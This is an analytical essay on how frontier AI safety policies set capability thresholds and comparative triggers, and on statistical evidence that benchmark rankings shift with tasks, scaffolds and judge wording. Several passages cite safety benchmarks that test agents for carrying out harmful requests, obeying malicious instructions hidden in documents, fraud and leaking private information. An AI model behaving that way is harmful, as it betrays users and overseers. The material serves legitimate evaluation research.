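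Some of these difficulties are smaller for research automation. Google DeepMind points out that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to get dangerous help from a model, but that no other group is likely to put much more effort into AI research than the company itself does. It can therefore look at how much its models speed up its own work, in addition to running tests, whereas a developer can't directly observe people who want to build weapons.

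A company can also change the cut-off itself. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which may draw on expert opinion as well as test results, to warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level. If the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the company may update the alert threshold as part of its response. This is sensible if the first threshold was too cautious, but outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from changing the threshold because a model had crossed it.

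### Whether to choose the tests in advance

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, relied on evaluations specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this approach with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough from each threshold. It argued that predefined tests might miss emerging risks or be too cautious. Its most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve them in advance. In the same revision, Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below.

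The current version of Anthropic's policy continues in this direction. Anthropic asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is under control, but does not specify what evidence the argument should use. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and would prefer third parties to judge whether the arguments are adequate. For now, its own commitments to outside review are limited. It promises a full external review when a risk report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company requests one. Microsoft defends verbal thresholds on similar grounds, saying they provide "important flexibility" while the understanding of frontier AI risk is still developing.

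Events have supported part of this argument. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was already within about a point of Magic's LiveCodeBench threshold, so a company that defined danger by such a score would soon have been applying its strictest safeguards to fairly ordinary models.

The argument for agreeing on scores before testing is that a developer who interprets results after seeing them has a strong financial incentive to choose a reassuring reading when several are defensible. By then it has paid for the model and may have a release date, which can influence even an honest developer's decision. Publishing the scores in advance also lets outsiders check the decision and gives the developer's staff an idea of how soon they will need stronger safeguards.

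In METR's template, for example, the company publishes two kinds of score for each dangerous ability before testing. One is an early warning score, below which the company is confident that a model has not reached the threshold. The other is its best estimate of how a model that had reached the threshold would score. If these were 50 and 70 on some test and a model scored 57, the company could not rule out the dangerous ability, but it would have a rough idea of how far the model was below the score it expected at the threshold. Because simple benchmarks are only proxies, METR suggests setting the cut-offs on them well below the scores of human experts.

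Scores agreed in advance can still change. Under the template, a committee reviews any change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the new version with a record of what it altered. This addresses most of Anthropic's complaint about tests that change quickly, because a company can replace a test between models as long as it doesn't do so in response to an awkward result. To address the worry about emerging risks, a high score on an agreed test should always lead to further investigation, but a low score should never be enough by itself to clear a model. Testers then remain free to add tests for dangers that nobody anticipated.

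Excessive caution is harder to avoid, because an early warning score low enough to catch dangerous models will also flag some harmless ones, and whoever sets the score must deal with the false alarms. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are a partial compromise. The company sets them before testing, which limits its freedom to reinterpret a result, but the framework does not list them, and the final decision may depart from them based on "holistic judgment".

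## Triggers that compare one model with another

Comparative triggers apply when one model is more capable than another, so unlike capability thresholds, they depend directly on how models rank. If two weak models swap places in the ranking, the developer of the newer one may have to file a report or may lose an exemption, even though neither model is any closer to a dangerous level of capability.

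### When Anthropic must publish a new analysis

Anthropic publishes a risk report on its publicly deployed models every three to six months. When it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already publicly analysed, it must also publish an analysis of that model. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. A similar rule covers models used only within the company. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that such a model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of every model it has analysed. The policy defines neither phrase, so Anthropic decides how large a difference is significant and which tests to compare.

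In May 2025 Anthropic had a more exact rule. It ran quick preliminary tests to check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively. A model qualified if either of two conditions held.

The first trigger was a fourfold increase in "Effective Compute" on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks. Effective Compute converts a gain in test scores into the extra computing power that would have produced it. Suppose training the old model with four times as much computing power would have raised its score from 50 to 58. A new model that scores 58 then counts as a fourfold increase, however much computing power its own training took.

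The second condition was that six months' worth of further training and better prompts and scaffolds had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no way to measure the improvement itself. The officer in charge of the policy could also order full testing at any time. Otherwise, under the policy, "no further testing is necessary".

The six-month condition doesn't depend on which model is ahead, so unstable rankings cannot affect it. But frequent deadlines can make evaluations worse. Anthropic doubled the original three-month interval in October 2024 after finding that teams were running evaluations often instead of making them thorough or improving their methods.

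Anthropic also used Effective Compute to define when it would pause training. If a model needed stronger security than the company could yet provide, it promised not to train another model of "comparable or greater capabilities", meaning one with at least as much Effective Compute, until the security was ready. If two models were nearly equal, the choice of tests could therefore have determined whether Anthropic had to stop a training run.

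A comparison also depends on which older models it includes. Under its February 2026 wording, Anthropic compared each new release with the models in its most recent risk report. Under the current wording, it also counts models it has analysed in a system card or another public document. Suppose a gain of 10 points is significant and three releases in a row each gain 4. Under the February wording, the third release is 12 points above the models in the last report, so Anthropic must analyse it. Under the current wording, if system cards have already analysed the first two releases, the third is only 4 points above the second and Anthropic doesn't have to do any further analysis. The public probably loses little, since those system cards are themselves analyses, but Anthropic aims to be more thorough in its risk reports.

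### Three readings of "more capable"

If a new model does better on every test, it is clearly more capable. When it does better on some and worse on others, the phrase has at least three readings:

- **Every test:** the new model is better on every relevant test.
- **Combined score:** it is better on a single score that combines the tests.
- **Any dangerous ability:** it is better at one or more dangerous abilities, even if it is worse at others.

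Suppose an old model scores 50 on cyber tests and 60 on biology tests, and a new one scores 65 and 55. The new model has gained 15 points on cyber and lost 5 on biology. Suppose also that a gain of at least 5 points is significant. If the combined score is a weighted average, and *w* is the share of the weight that goes to cyber, the combined score changes by

15*w* − 5(1 − *w*) = 20*w* − 5.

| Reading | Change | Significantly more capable? |
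|---|---|---|
| Every test | +15 on cyber, −5 on biology | No |
| Combined score, equal weights | +5 | Yes, just |
| Combined score, one cyber test and three biology tests | 0 | No |
| Any dangerous ability | +15 on cyber | Yes |

The combined score rises by 5 points only if cyber has at least half the weight. A developer that averages one cyber test and three biology tests gives cyber a quarter of the weight, perhaps without thinking of this as a choice. If the new model loses 5 points on each biology test, the average does not change.

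The reading that looks at any single dangerous ability triggers most often. If every score rises by at least 5 points, so does any weighted average of them, and if an average rises by 5 points, at least one of its scores must have risen by that much. This reading therefore triggers whenever either of the others does, and also in cases like the four-test average, where neither does.

Requiring a gain on every test leaves many pairs of models unordered, including the pair in the example. If two models were equally likely to lead on each of *k* independent tests, the chance that one led on all *k* would be 2 × (1/2)^*k*. That is one half with two tests, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten. Real tests are far from independent, because a strong model tends to do well on most of them, and a new generation of models may well beat the old one on everything. But unordered pairs should be common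 among models of similar overall strength, and adding a test can increase their number but not reduce it.

A trigger that responds to a gain in any dangerous ability is prone to false alarms. Suppose a new model is no better than the old one at anything, but each test has a 5 percent chance of showing a significant gain by luck. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A developer can remove most false alarms by repeating the tests that showed a gain, using fresh questions, before starting a full assessment.

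This reading still seems right for dangerous abilities. A criminal who wants to break into a bank benefits from the extra 15 points whatever the model scores on biology, so the loss there does not offset the gain. The combined score is a poor reason to ignore a large gain in one area, but it has some merit as an additional trigger, since luck on separate tests tends to average out and a general improvement may matter in ways that no test of a particular danger measures.

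Anthropic's 2025 rule leaned towards a combined score. The company planned to track Effective Compute on a weighted set of tests in areas such as coding and science, although it called the method an open research question. The current rule could mean any of the three. Even if it means any dangerous ability, the new model in the example may not meet it, because the model's large improvement is in hacking, which is not among the risks that the clause lists. The model is slightly worse in an area that the clause does cover.

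The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, June 2026), a proposal to governments, is much clearer. A large developer would have to publish a system card for a generally available model that is "materially more capable" than its earlier models in any one of four risk categories: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research. The new model in the example would need one because of its cyber scores. A developer would also have to publish one if it released a model with materially weaker safeguards than it had given an earlier model of comparable or greater ability. This second condition covers releases that become more dangerous without any gain in test scores. "Materially" is still open to interpretation, but averaging across categories could no longer hide a gain in one of them.

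### Which models count as frontier models

Comparisons also help decide which models the rules cover. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks. It quotes a similar definition from the Frontier Model Forum, under which a frontier model outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The Forum's comparison can use a range of ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. It is unclear whether a model that does better on some of these and worse on others would count as frontier.

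The EU's AI Act has the same problem. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* quotes as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models. Suppose one leading model is best at hacking and another is best at biology. If a model had to match both at everything, neither leader would count as having high-impact capabilities. Lawyers presumably have to read the definition more loosely, but it does not specify whether to compare overall ability or each ability separately.

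A definition based on time also depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose the best model scored 70 a year ago and the best one today scores 90. Any model scoring between 70 and 90 is less than a year behind, and a small change in the tests will rarely move one out of that group. If today's best model scores 72, the group spans only two points. As Brundage and colleagues point out, few models then qualify. A slightly different test could easily admit or remove several.

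Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition would miss a specialised model with a dangerous ability but poor general scores. One remedy they suggest is to set one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, so that a model crossing any of them would meet the definition. They also consider letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions to reduce the burden on harmless models caught by the thresholds.

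Legislators have mostly avoided these difficulties by using computing power and money to decide who is covered. These are cruder measures of danger, but a company can find out in advance whether it exceeds the thresholds. Anthropic's proposal to governments would select developers by their training compute and their revenue or research spending, and would compare models only to decide when a system card is due. OpenAI likewise uses the definitions in California and EU law to set the scope of its governance framework.

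### Exemptions for models like one already assessed

The triggers so far add work when a new model is better than an old one. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also has an exemption that removes work when it is not. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
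2. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, such as in their design or safeguards, that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that it has increased.

Comparing models serves a sensible purpose, because a developer may not need to assess each one equally thoroughly. In a talk on the rules, *The EU Code of Practice*, the speaker imagines Anthropic training three models together, with Opus the strongest, Sonnet next and Haiku the weakest. If the company can show that Opus is safe, and gives the other two similar safeguards, it can spend most of its effort on assessing Opus.

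The developer applies the test to each risk separately. In the worked example, the lower biology scores could support an exemption for biological risk, while the cyber scores would require a full assessment of cyber risk. This approach is close to looking at any dangerous ability. The developer would still have to decide whether the cyber scores are also evidence about biological risk, for instance because the cyber tests also measure how well the model carries out long tasks on its own.

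When a model is exempt for a given risk, its developer faces less outside scrutiny. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, the developer need not have independent evaluators test the model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to study that risk after release. If the exemption covers every risk, the developer can also skip the updated report that it would otherwise send to the EU's AI Office every six months for its most capable models. It must still explain to the AI Office why the model qualifies.

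How well the exemption works depends on how many benchmarks the developer runs. Suppose a new model is more dangerous than the reference but has a 30 percent chance of scoring lower on any one benchmark. A developer that runs one benchmark will wrongly find the model's scores low enough 30 percent of the time. If it runs five independent benchmarks, that happens about once in 400 times. Extra benchmarks can only take the exemption away, so a developer that wants it has a reason to run few. But with many benchmarks, even an equally capable model will usually score higher on at least one. The Code partly allows for this by letting developers disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. It also tells them to leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error, which makes the exemption harder to get.

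The developer must normally have completed a full assessment of the reference model itself, which makes it hard to exempt a long series of models that each improve slightly on the last. A model released before the Code came out in July 2025 can serve without one if the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the most advanced models of that time. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

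Under a separate exemption, a developer does not have to follow the Code's rules on protecting a model from theft if the model's capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. This is convincing only if the free model is at least as good at everything dangerous. The Code does not name any tests for this comparison. If "inferior" referred to an overall score, a developer could leave an exceptionally good hacking model poorly guarded because it was bad at biology and chemistry.

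### When a rival releases a dangerous model

Some policies let a developer change its safeguards in response to what competitors do. OpenAI says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

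The justification is that strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can use another model instead. This holds only for abilities in which the rival's model is about as good or better. Suppose OpenAI had the old model from the example, and a rival released the new one without safeguards. Hackers would have little reason to use OpenAI's model, since the rival's would score 15 points higher on cyber. But OpenAI's model would still be 5 points better at biology. Even if the rival's model ranked higher overall, that would not justify weakening OpenAI's biological safeguards, because doing so might help someone the rival's model could not.

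One of Anthropic's commitments applies only when it leads its competitors. If it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. A competitor's progress could therefore end the delay even if Anthropic's own model hasn't changed.

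"Highly capable" means past the threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, called an earlier version of that threshold "a very high bar".

If the comparison between models is unclear, OpenAI's safeguards stay as they are, but Anthropic's promise to delay does not apply. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has changed the situation before it relaxes any safeguards, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is ahead, and adds that it might pause in other circumstances anyway.

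Anthropic may defend a decision to proceed partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. It must then publish what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards compare with its competitors'. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

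### What a wrong comparison costs

Unstable rankings do limited harm when a comparison only determines when a company reassesses a model. Anthropic's current rule leads to a published analysis, and the company judges separately whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the new model scores too high by chance, the company does some unnecessary work. The next risk report should cover the model within six months even if an unlucky test result hides a real improvement.

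The extra work can take weeks, though. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, and in 2025 Anthropic aimed to finish its full testing within about a month. If every small gain led to a full assessment of every risk, testers could have too little time to improve their methods, as happened under the three-month rule. It would be better to reassess only the abilities that have improved. The new model in the example would then get a new cyber assessment, and biology testing could wait until the next scheduled assessment.

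A comparison that lets a developer skip an assessment can do more harm than one that requires it. The assessment that follows a false alarm tends to correct the error by showing that the model is no more dangerous than before. A wrong exemption removes the tests that would probably reveal the mistake, and under the Code it can also remove the six-monthly updates. It can also cost far more than an unnecessary assessment. Suppose a full assessment costs $1 million and would reliably prevent $1 billion of damage if the model were dangerous. It is worth doing whenever the chance of that danger is more than 1 in 1,000, and a lower average score on a few quick benchmarks can hardly show that the chance is smaller.

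A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, so an old model that scores 60 on a biology test is not necessarily more capable than a new one that scores 55. Users may have spent months improving the old model's prompts and scaffolds, while testers may have had the new model for only a week. Before using such a comparison to skip an assessment, a developer should retest both models using the same tests, tools and effort.

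## How unstable model rankings are, and why

Even when a developer gives two models the same tests, tools and effort, its choice of tests and tools can determine which model ranks higher. Hardy and colleagues measured how much rankings of AI agents depend on such choices, using about 30,000 runs on 22 benchmarks. Almost all the runs, and all the detailed results, come from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison by researchers at Princeton University. Its tasks include rebooking flights, fixing software and reproducing the results of scientific papers. It covers 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning-effort level of a model separately. The other 13 benchmarks had only enough tasks for a rough check.

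### Ranking products and ranking models

The main measure is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between the things being ranked, so it depends on what is being ranked. A company choosing a finished product compares model A in its scaffold with model B in its scaffold. If A leads because its scaffold is good, the lead is real, since the scaffold comes with the product. Reliability for these fixed pairs of model and scaffold was 0.94 to 0.99. Someone comparing the models themselves has to treat the same lead as error, because a different scaffold might remove it. Reliability for models alone was only 0.15 to 0.84.

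| Benchmark | Tasks | Fixed pairs | Models alone | Models alone, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 300 | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AssistantBench (web research) | 33 | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software repair) | 50 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
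| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 102 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 45 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |

These figures are easier to judge as the chance of putting two randomly chosen models in the right order. If abilities and errors both follow bell curves, a test with reliability R does so with probability

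1/2 + arcsin(√R)/π.

At a reliability of 0.15, the chance of ranking two models in the right order is 63 percent, not much better than a coin toss. For the best benchmark in the table, the chance is 87 percent, so about one pair of models in eight is still ranked wrongly. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, it is between 92 and 98 percent.

Having many tasks isn't enough to make a benchmark good at ranking models. The two with about 300 tasks each are among the four worst, and the best has 45.

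The estimates for single benchmarks are rough, though. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, typically a general-purpose one and one or two built for the benchmark, and on some benchmarks few models ran in more than one. USACO had 13 models and 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds, and the benchmark's figure of 0.38 must depend heavily on the assumptions of the statistical model. Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely the rankings of the same models on the same tasks would match between two scaffolds. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, but the 95 percent interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58. It is fairly safe to conclude that scaffolds can change rankings, but how much they do so on a given benchmark is much less certain.

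### Why more tasks stop helping

Suppose every model attempts the same *n* tasks in the same *a* scaffolds. The reliability of the resulting ranking of models is then

reliability = M / (M + IM/n + MA/a + e/(na)).

Each term is a variance, a measure of spread. M comes from lasting differences between models. IM comes from interactions between models and tasks, and is large when different tasks suit different models. MA comes from the same kind of interaction between models and scaffolds. The remainder, e, includes luck on a single attempt. Testing on more tasks averages out IM, testing in more scaffolds averages out MA, and doing either reduces e.

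Take M = 1, IM = 2, MA = 1 and e = 3.29. (The last number is the variance that this kind of statistical model assigns to chance in any single pass-or-fail result.) With 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds,

reliability = 1 / (1 + 2/50 + 1/2 + 3.29/100) = 1/1.573 = 0.64.

The error terms add up to 0.573, and the scaffolds account for 0.5 of that. Adding tasks can reduce only the rest.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
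|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 0.66 |
| unlimited | 2 | unlimited | 0.67 |
| 50 | 6 | 300 | 0.82 |

Tripling the number of scaffolds helps far more than multiplying the number of tasks by ten, and it needs fewer than a third as many runs. If IM were 100 and MA were 0.1, adding tasks would be the better choice, so a developer has to estimate the variances before it spends the money. On the nine real benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues found that even unlimited tasks of the same kind would raise reliability by at most 0.10, with the largest gain on τ-bench Airline.

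Choosing better tasks has the same limit. In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a test that adapts to the model taking it, as some university entrance exams do for candidates. In its 353 tasks, a model must find and repair security flaws in a codebase, which is closer to defence than to attack. They ran nine frontier models in two scaffolds, and the best combination succeeded on 28.33 percent of the tasks.

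If tasks are otherwise equally good at separating strong models from weak ones, the information a task provides about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task the model has an even chance of solving and 0.0475 for one it solves 5 percent of the time, so one task of the first kind provides about as much information as five of the second. Luo and colleagues selected or wrote tasks near each model's level and got comparable estimates of ability with up to 29.5 percent fewer tasks. However, they estimated the ability of a model in a particular scaffold, so their method reduces the error that comes from tasks but does not change MA/a.

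### The extra error in a score

Difficulty that all the models share cancels out of a ranking but not out of a score. For scores, the formula therefore needs three more variances: I for differences in difficulty between tasks, A for differences in quality between scaffolds, and IA for scaffolds that suit particular tasks. It becomes

reliability of a score = M / (M + (I + IM)/n + (A + MA)/a + (IA + e)/(na)).

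If I is 6 and A and IA are both 1, the figure for the test with 50 tasks and 2 scaffolds drops from 0.64 to 0.45. Adding unlimited tasks would raise it only to 0.50, while using six scaffolds with the same 50 tasks would raise it to 0.66.

The large value for I is realistic. On the Princeton leaderboard, differences in difficulty between tasks on the same benchmark accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in results, and differences between benchmarks for another 26 percent. Lasting differences between models accounted for about 3 percent. Hardy and colleagues' estimates of score reliability stayed near zero on several benchmarks even with more tasks, and they concluded that the leaderboard had too little signal for any reliable absolute scoring. They used a simpler method that treats a pass or fail as an ordinary number, so their results are not directly comparable with the reliabilities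 in the first table.

A developer can avoid part of this error by keeping the tasks and scaffold the same and setting its cut-off for that exact version of the test, but it can't control which scaffolds other people will use.

### What the test contains

A benchmark's name is often a poor guide to its questions. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) used language models to label 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other features. It then compared 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on about 33,000 of the English questions. The study mostly covers capability, in the form of knowledge and reasoning, but includes some questions about values.

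Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 31 (29.5 percent) changed order between science questions and questions on art and sports. The median model's best and worst ranks across subjects were five places apart. Among pairs within 5 points of each other in total accuracy, the median pair differed by an average of 4.70 points within each subject, but these differences partly cancelled out, leaving a median gap of 1.24 points in total accuracy.

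A second experiment in the same study is closer to an ordinary choice of test than a comparison of subjects as different as art and science. It used 100 simulated draws and chose sets of 1,000 questions in four ways: at random, by sampling across subjects, and by copying the mix of subjects in two popular general tests, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. Questions on the humanities and social sciences make up more than half of MixEval and about a quarter of Chatbot Arena. Changing the method moved a model's accuracy by 3.4 points on average and by 5 at most, and it produced statistically significant changes in rank in 53.3 percent of the comparisons. With so many draws, even a small shift in a model's usual rank can be statistically significant, so the leaderboard could still keep roughly the same order. For a model close to a cut-off, a 5-point change in accuracy may matter more than the changes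 in rank.

Using several benchmarks averages out such advantages. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the ranking's reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. By the bell-curve formula, that raises the chance of ordering two models correctly from 73 to 83 percent.

Most of the gain comes from two terms. In their combined analysis, the variance from lasting differences between models is about 0.61. Advantages that models have on particular benchmarks contribute 0.27, and advantages that depend on both the benchmark and the scaffold contribute another 0.30. With one benchmark and one scaffold, both count in full. With nine benchmarks, their total falls from 0.57 to 0.06. The variance from models suiting particular scaffolds, 0.13, stays the same. Leaving out the small terms for tasks, this gives

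one benchmark: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.57 + 0.13) = 0.47

nine benchmarks: 0.61 / (0.61 + 0.06 + 0.13) = 0.76,

which is close to the published projections.

Spreading tasks across benchmarks can also save money. Running everything on the leaderboard cost more than $47,000. Running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost $8,144 and give a projected reliability of 0.71.

These are calculations from existing data, and nobody has yet run the cheaper design as an experiment. Some outside evidence supports the combined analysis. Its ranking of models agreed better with four other agent benchmarks than a ranking by simple average scores did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.46. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. But each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and none of the four differences was statistically conclusive.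 Removing CORE-Bench Hard reduced the reliability of the combined ranking more than removing any other benchmark.

The combined ranking measures whatever helps a model with airline bookings, physics programs and web searches alike, so a developer shouldn't copy the design too literally. For a threshold about hacking, several different tests of hacking would be more useful than nine unrelated benchmarks. The reasons for combining tests still apply within hacking, since one test may favour a model that is good at cryptography and another a model that is good at attacking websites.

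### Scaffolds, settings and effort

*When Agents Fail*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), ranks scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, by how well they work with different models. The main experiment combined four general-purpose scaffolds with up to four models on six benchmarks, and the whole study produced 52,168 runs. The order of the scaffolds changed from model to model and from benchmark to benchmark. This matters for ranking models too, because if one scaffold suits model A and another suits model B, the gap between A and B depends on which scaffold the tester uses.

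Zhang and colleagues also separated solving a task from finishing properly, which means that the run ends normally and leaves something the grader can assess. A run that crashes usually counts as a failure, but it is weak evidence of whether the model could have done the task. For each pairing of a model and a scaffold, they compared the actual rate of proper finishes with the rate predicted from averages. If a model finishes 80 percent of its runs on average, a scaffold 85 percent, and all pairings together 75 percent, the expected rate for that pairing is 80 + 85 − 75 = 90 percent. An actual rate of 70 percent would mean that the two work badly together. These differences changed direction between benchmarks, so a developer can't measure how well a model suits a scaffold on one benchmark and apply the same correction to all the others.

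A joint exercise by government institutes found that changing an agent's settings had much smaller effects. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), testers from the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia ran two open models, called E and F, on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and the easier InterCode, which has 79 challenges. Each model attempted each task ten times. The testers then changed one setting at a time: the instructions, the available tools, the limit on how much text the model could process, or the temperature, which controls how random its output is.

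Neither changing the instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect on success. The choice of benchmark mattered most. In the comparison of instructions, model E solved 67.5 percent of the InterCode tasks and 10.5 percent of the Cybench tasks with the standard wording, while model F solved 56.5 and 8.2 percent. Model E stayed ahead when the testers changed the instructions, so the ranking was stable even though both models scored far lower on Cybench, which tests the same broad ability as InterCode.

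This doesn't contradict the evidence that scaffolds matter, because the changes were mild. When the testers took away the tool for running Python programs, the models often ran Python from the command line instead. The testers also used only two models, and the estimates were imprecise.

Temperature was the exception, though the report is inconsistent about it. According to its main analysis, model E did worse at higher temperatures and model F did not, but the recommendations at the end say the opposite. On InterCode, model E's average score fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15. If model F's score stayed the same, a fall of that size would be more than enough to reverse their ranking.

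The exercise also shows how easily testers can underestimate a model. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment, such as missing files or services, in 40 percent of model F's failed runs and 13 percent of model E's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues note that a better model might have found a way around most such problems. But these faults can change how two models rank when they affect one more than the other, and they make it easier to wrongly conclude that neither is dangerous when they affect both.

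Results also depend on the number of attempts. On InterCode, model E solved 49 percent of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and model F did so for 57 percent. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a task, ten independent attempts give it a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can tell when an attack has worked may only need one success. Model E hit its text limit in about 81 percent of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the limit produced almost no additional successes. The institutes warn that stronger models may make better use of a higher limit.

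The reliability figures for models alone have a further limitation for safety thresholds, because they treat a model's ability as its average over scaffolds, whereas a determined attacker will look for the scaffold that works best. Suppose model A scores 40, 45 and 70 in three scaffolds and model B scores 58, 60 and 62. Model B has the higher average, but model A is more useful to someone who knows which scaffold to choose. Testing in more scaffolds makes the average more reliable and is also more likely to find a scaffold in which the model scores unusually well.

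### Studies of harmful behaviour

Much of the research on unstable rankings measures whether models behave harmfully, not whether they have a dangerous ability. Examples include *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, and the other half of the institutes' joint exercise, which tested agents on fraud and on leaking private information. These studies can't show that capability rankings are unstable, but they are informative about AI judges, which some capability tests also use to grade written answers.

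In the first of them, only the wording of the judge's instructions changed, across 12 versions. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same answers to 400 harmful requests each time. Depending on the wording, the judge rated between 13.3 and 37.5 percent of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful. Even when the instructions kept the same structure and definition of harm, differences in phrasing moved one model's rate by 20.1 percentage points. The rankings were steadier, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89.

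Most of the variation came from requests involving copyright, where the rate of harmful answers varied by 39.6 points. The rate varied by only 4.3 points for chemical and biological requests and 3.5 for cybercrime, the subjects that frontier safety policies focus on most. The chemical and biological figure may be small partly because the judge rated few of those answers harmful under any wording, but that explanation works less well for cybercrime, where the average rate was 15 percent. At least with this judge, it seems to have been clearer whether an answer helps a criminal than whether it copies too much of a book.

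*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* scored 13 models' answers to questions from five benchmarks, applying each benchmark's scoring method to all the answers. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's rate of unsafe answers more than changing the questions did, with a standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099. This pattern held for only 8 of the 13 models, and the paper reports it as suggestive. In the most extreme case, a scoring method that counts almost any answer as unsafe rated 97 percent of the answers to its own benchmark's questions unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe.

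*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* compared model rankings from four benchmarks and found that they agreed no better than chance. The benchmarks test different kinds of misbehaviour, such as carrying out a harmful request and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document, so there was little reason to expect them to rank models in the same order.

A model can also look safe in a test of behaviour because it isn't capable enough to complete a harmful task. In the joint exercise, the Canadian testers found that models working in Farsi sometimes left a harmful task half finished when they would have completed it in English. This was because the models had trouble operating the translated tools, not because they were being more careful. The testers expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

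### What stays put

Rankings tend to hold at the top and bottom and move in the middle, as they did in the tests of harmful behaviour. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, one model adapted for finance moved across nine places. Even the top and bottom places are not always stable. MiniMax M2 came out safest or tied for safest with all 12 wordings of the judge's instructions, but in about half of the study's resamples of the requests, the wording determined whether it came out safer than GPT-4.1. Scaffold rankings follow the same general pattern. OpenCode was consistently the best overall, and the places below it depended on which models and benchmarks Zhang and colleagues included.

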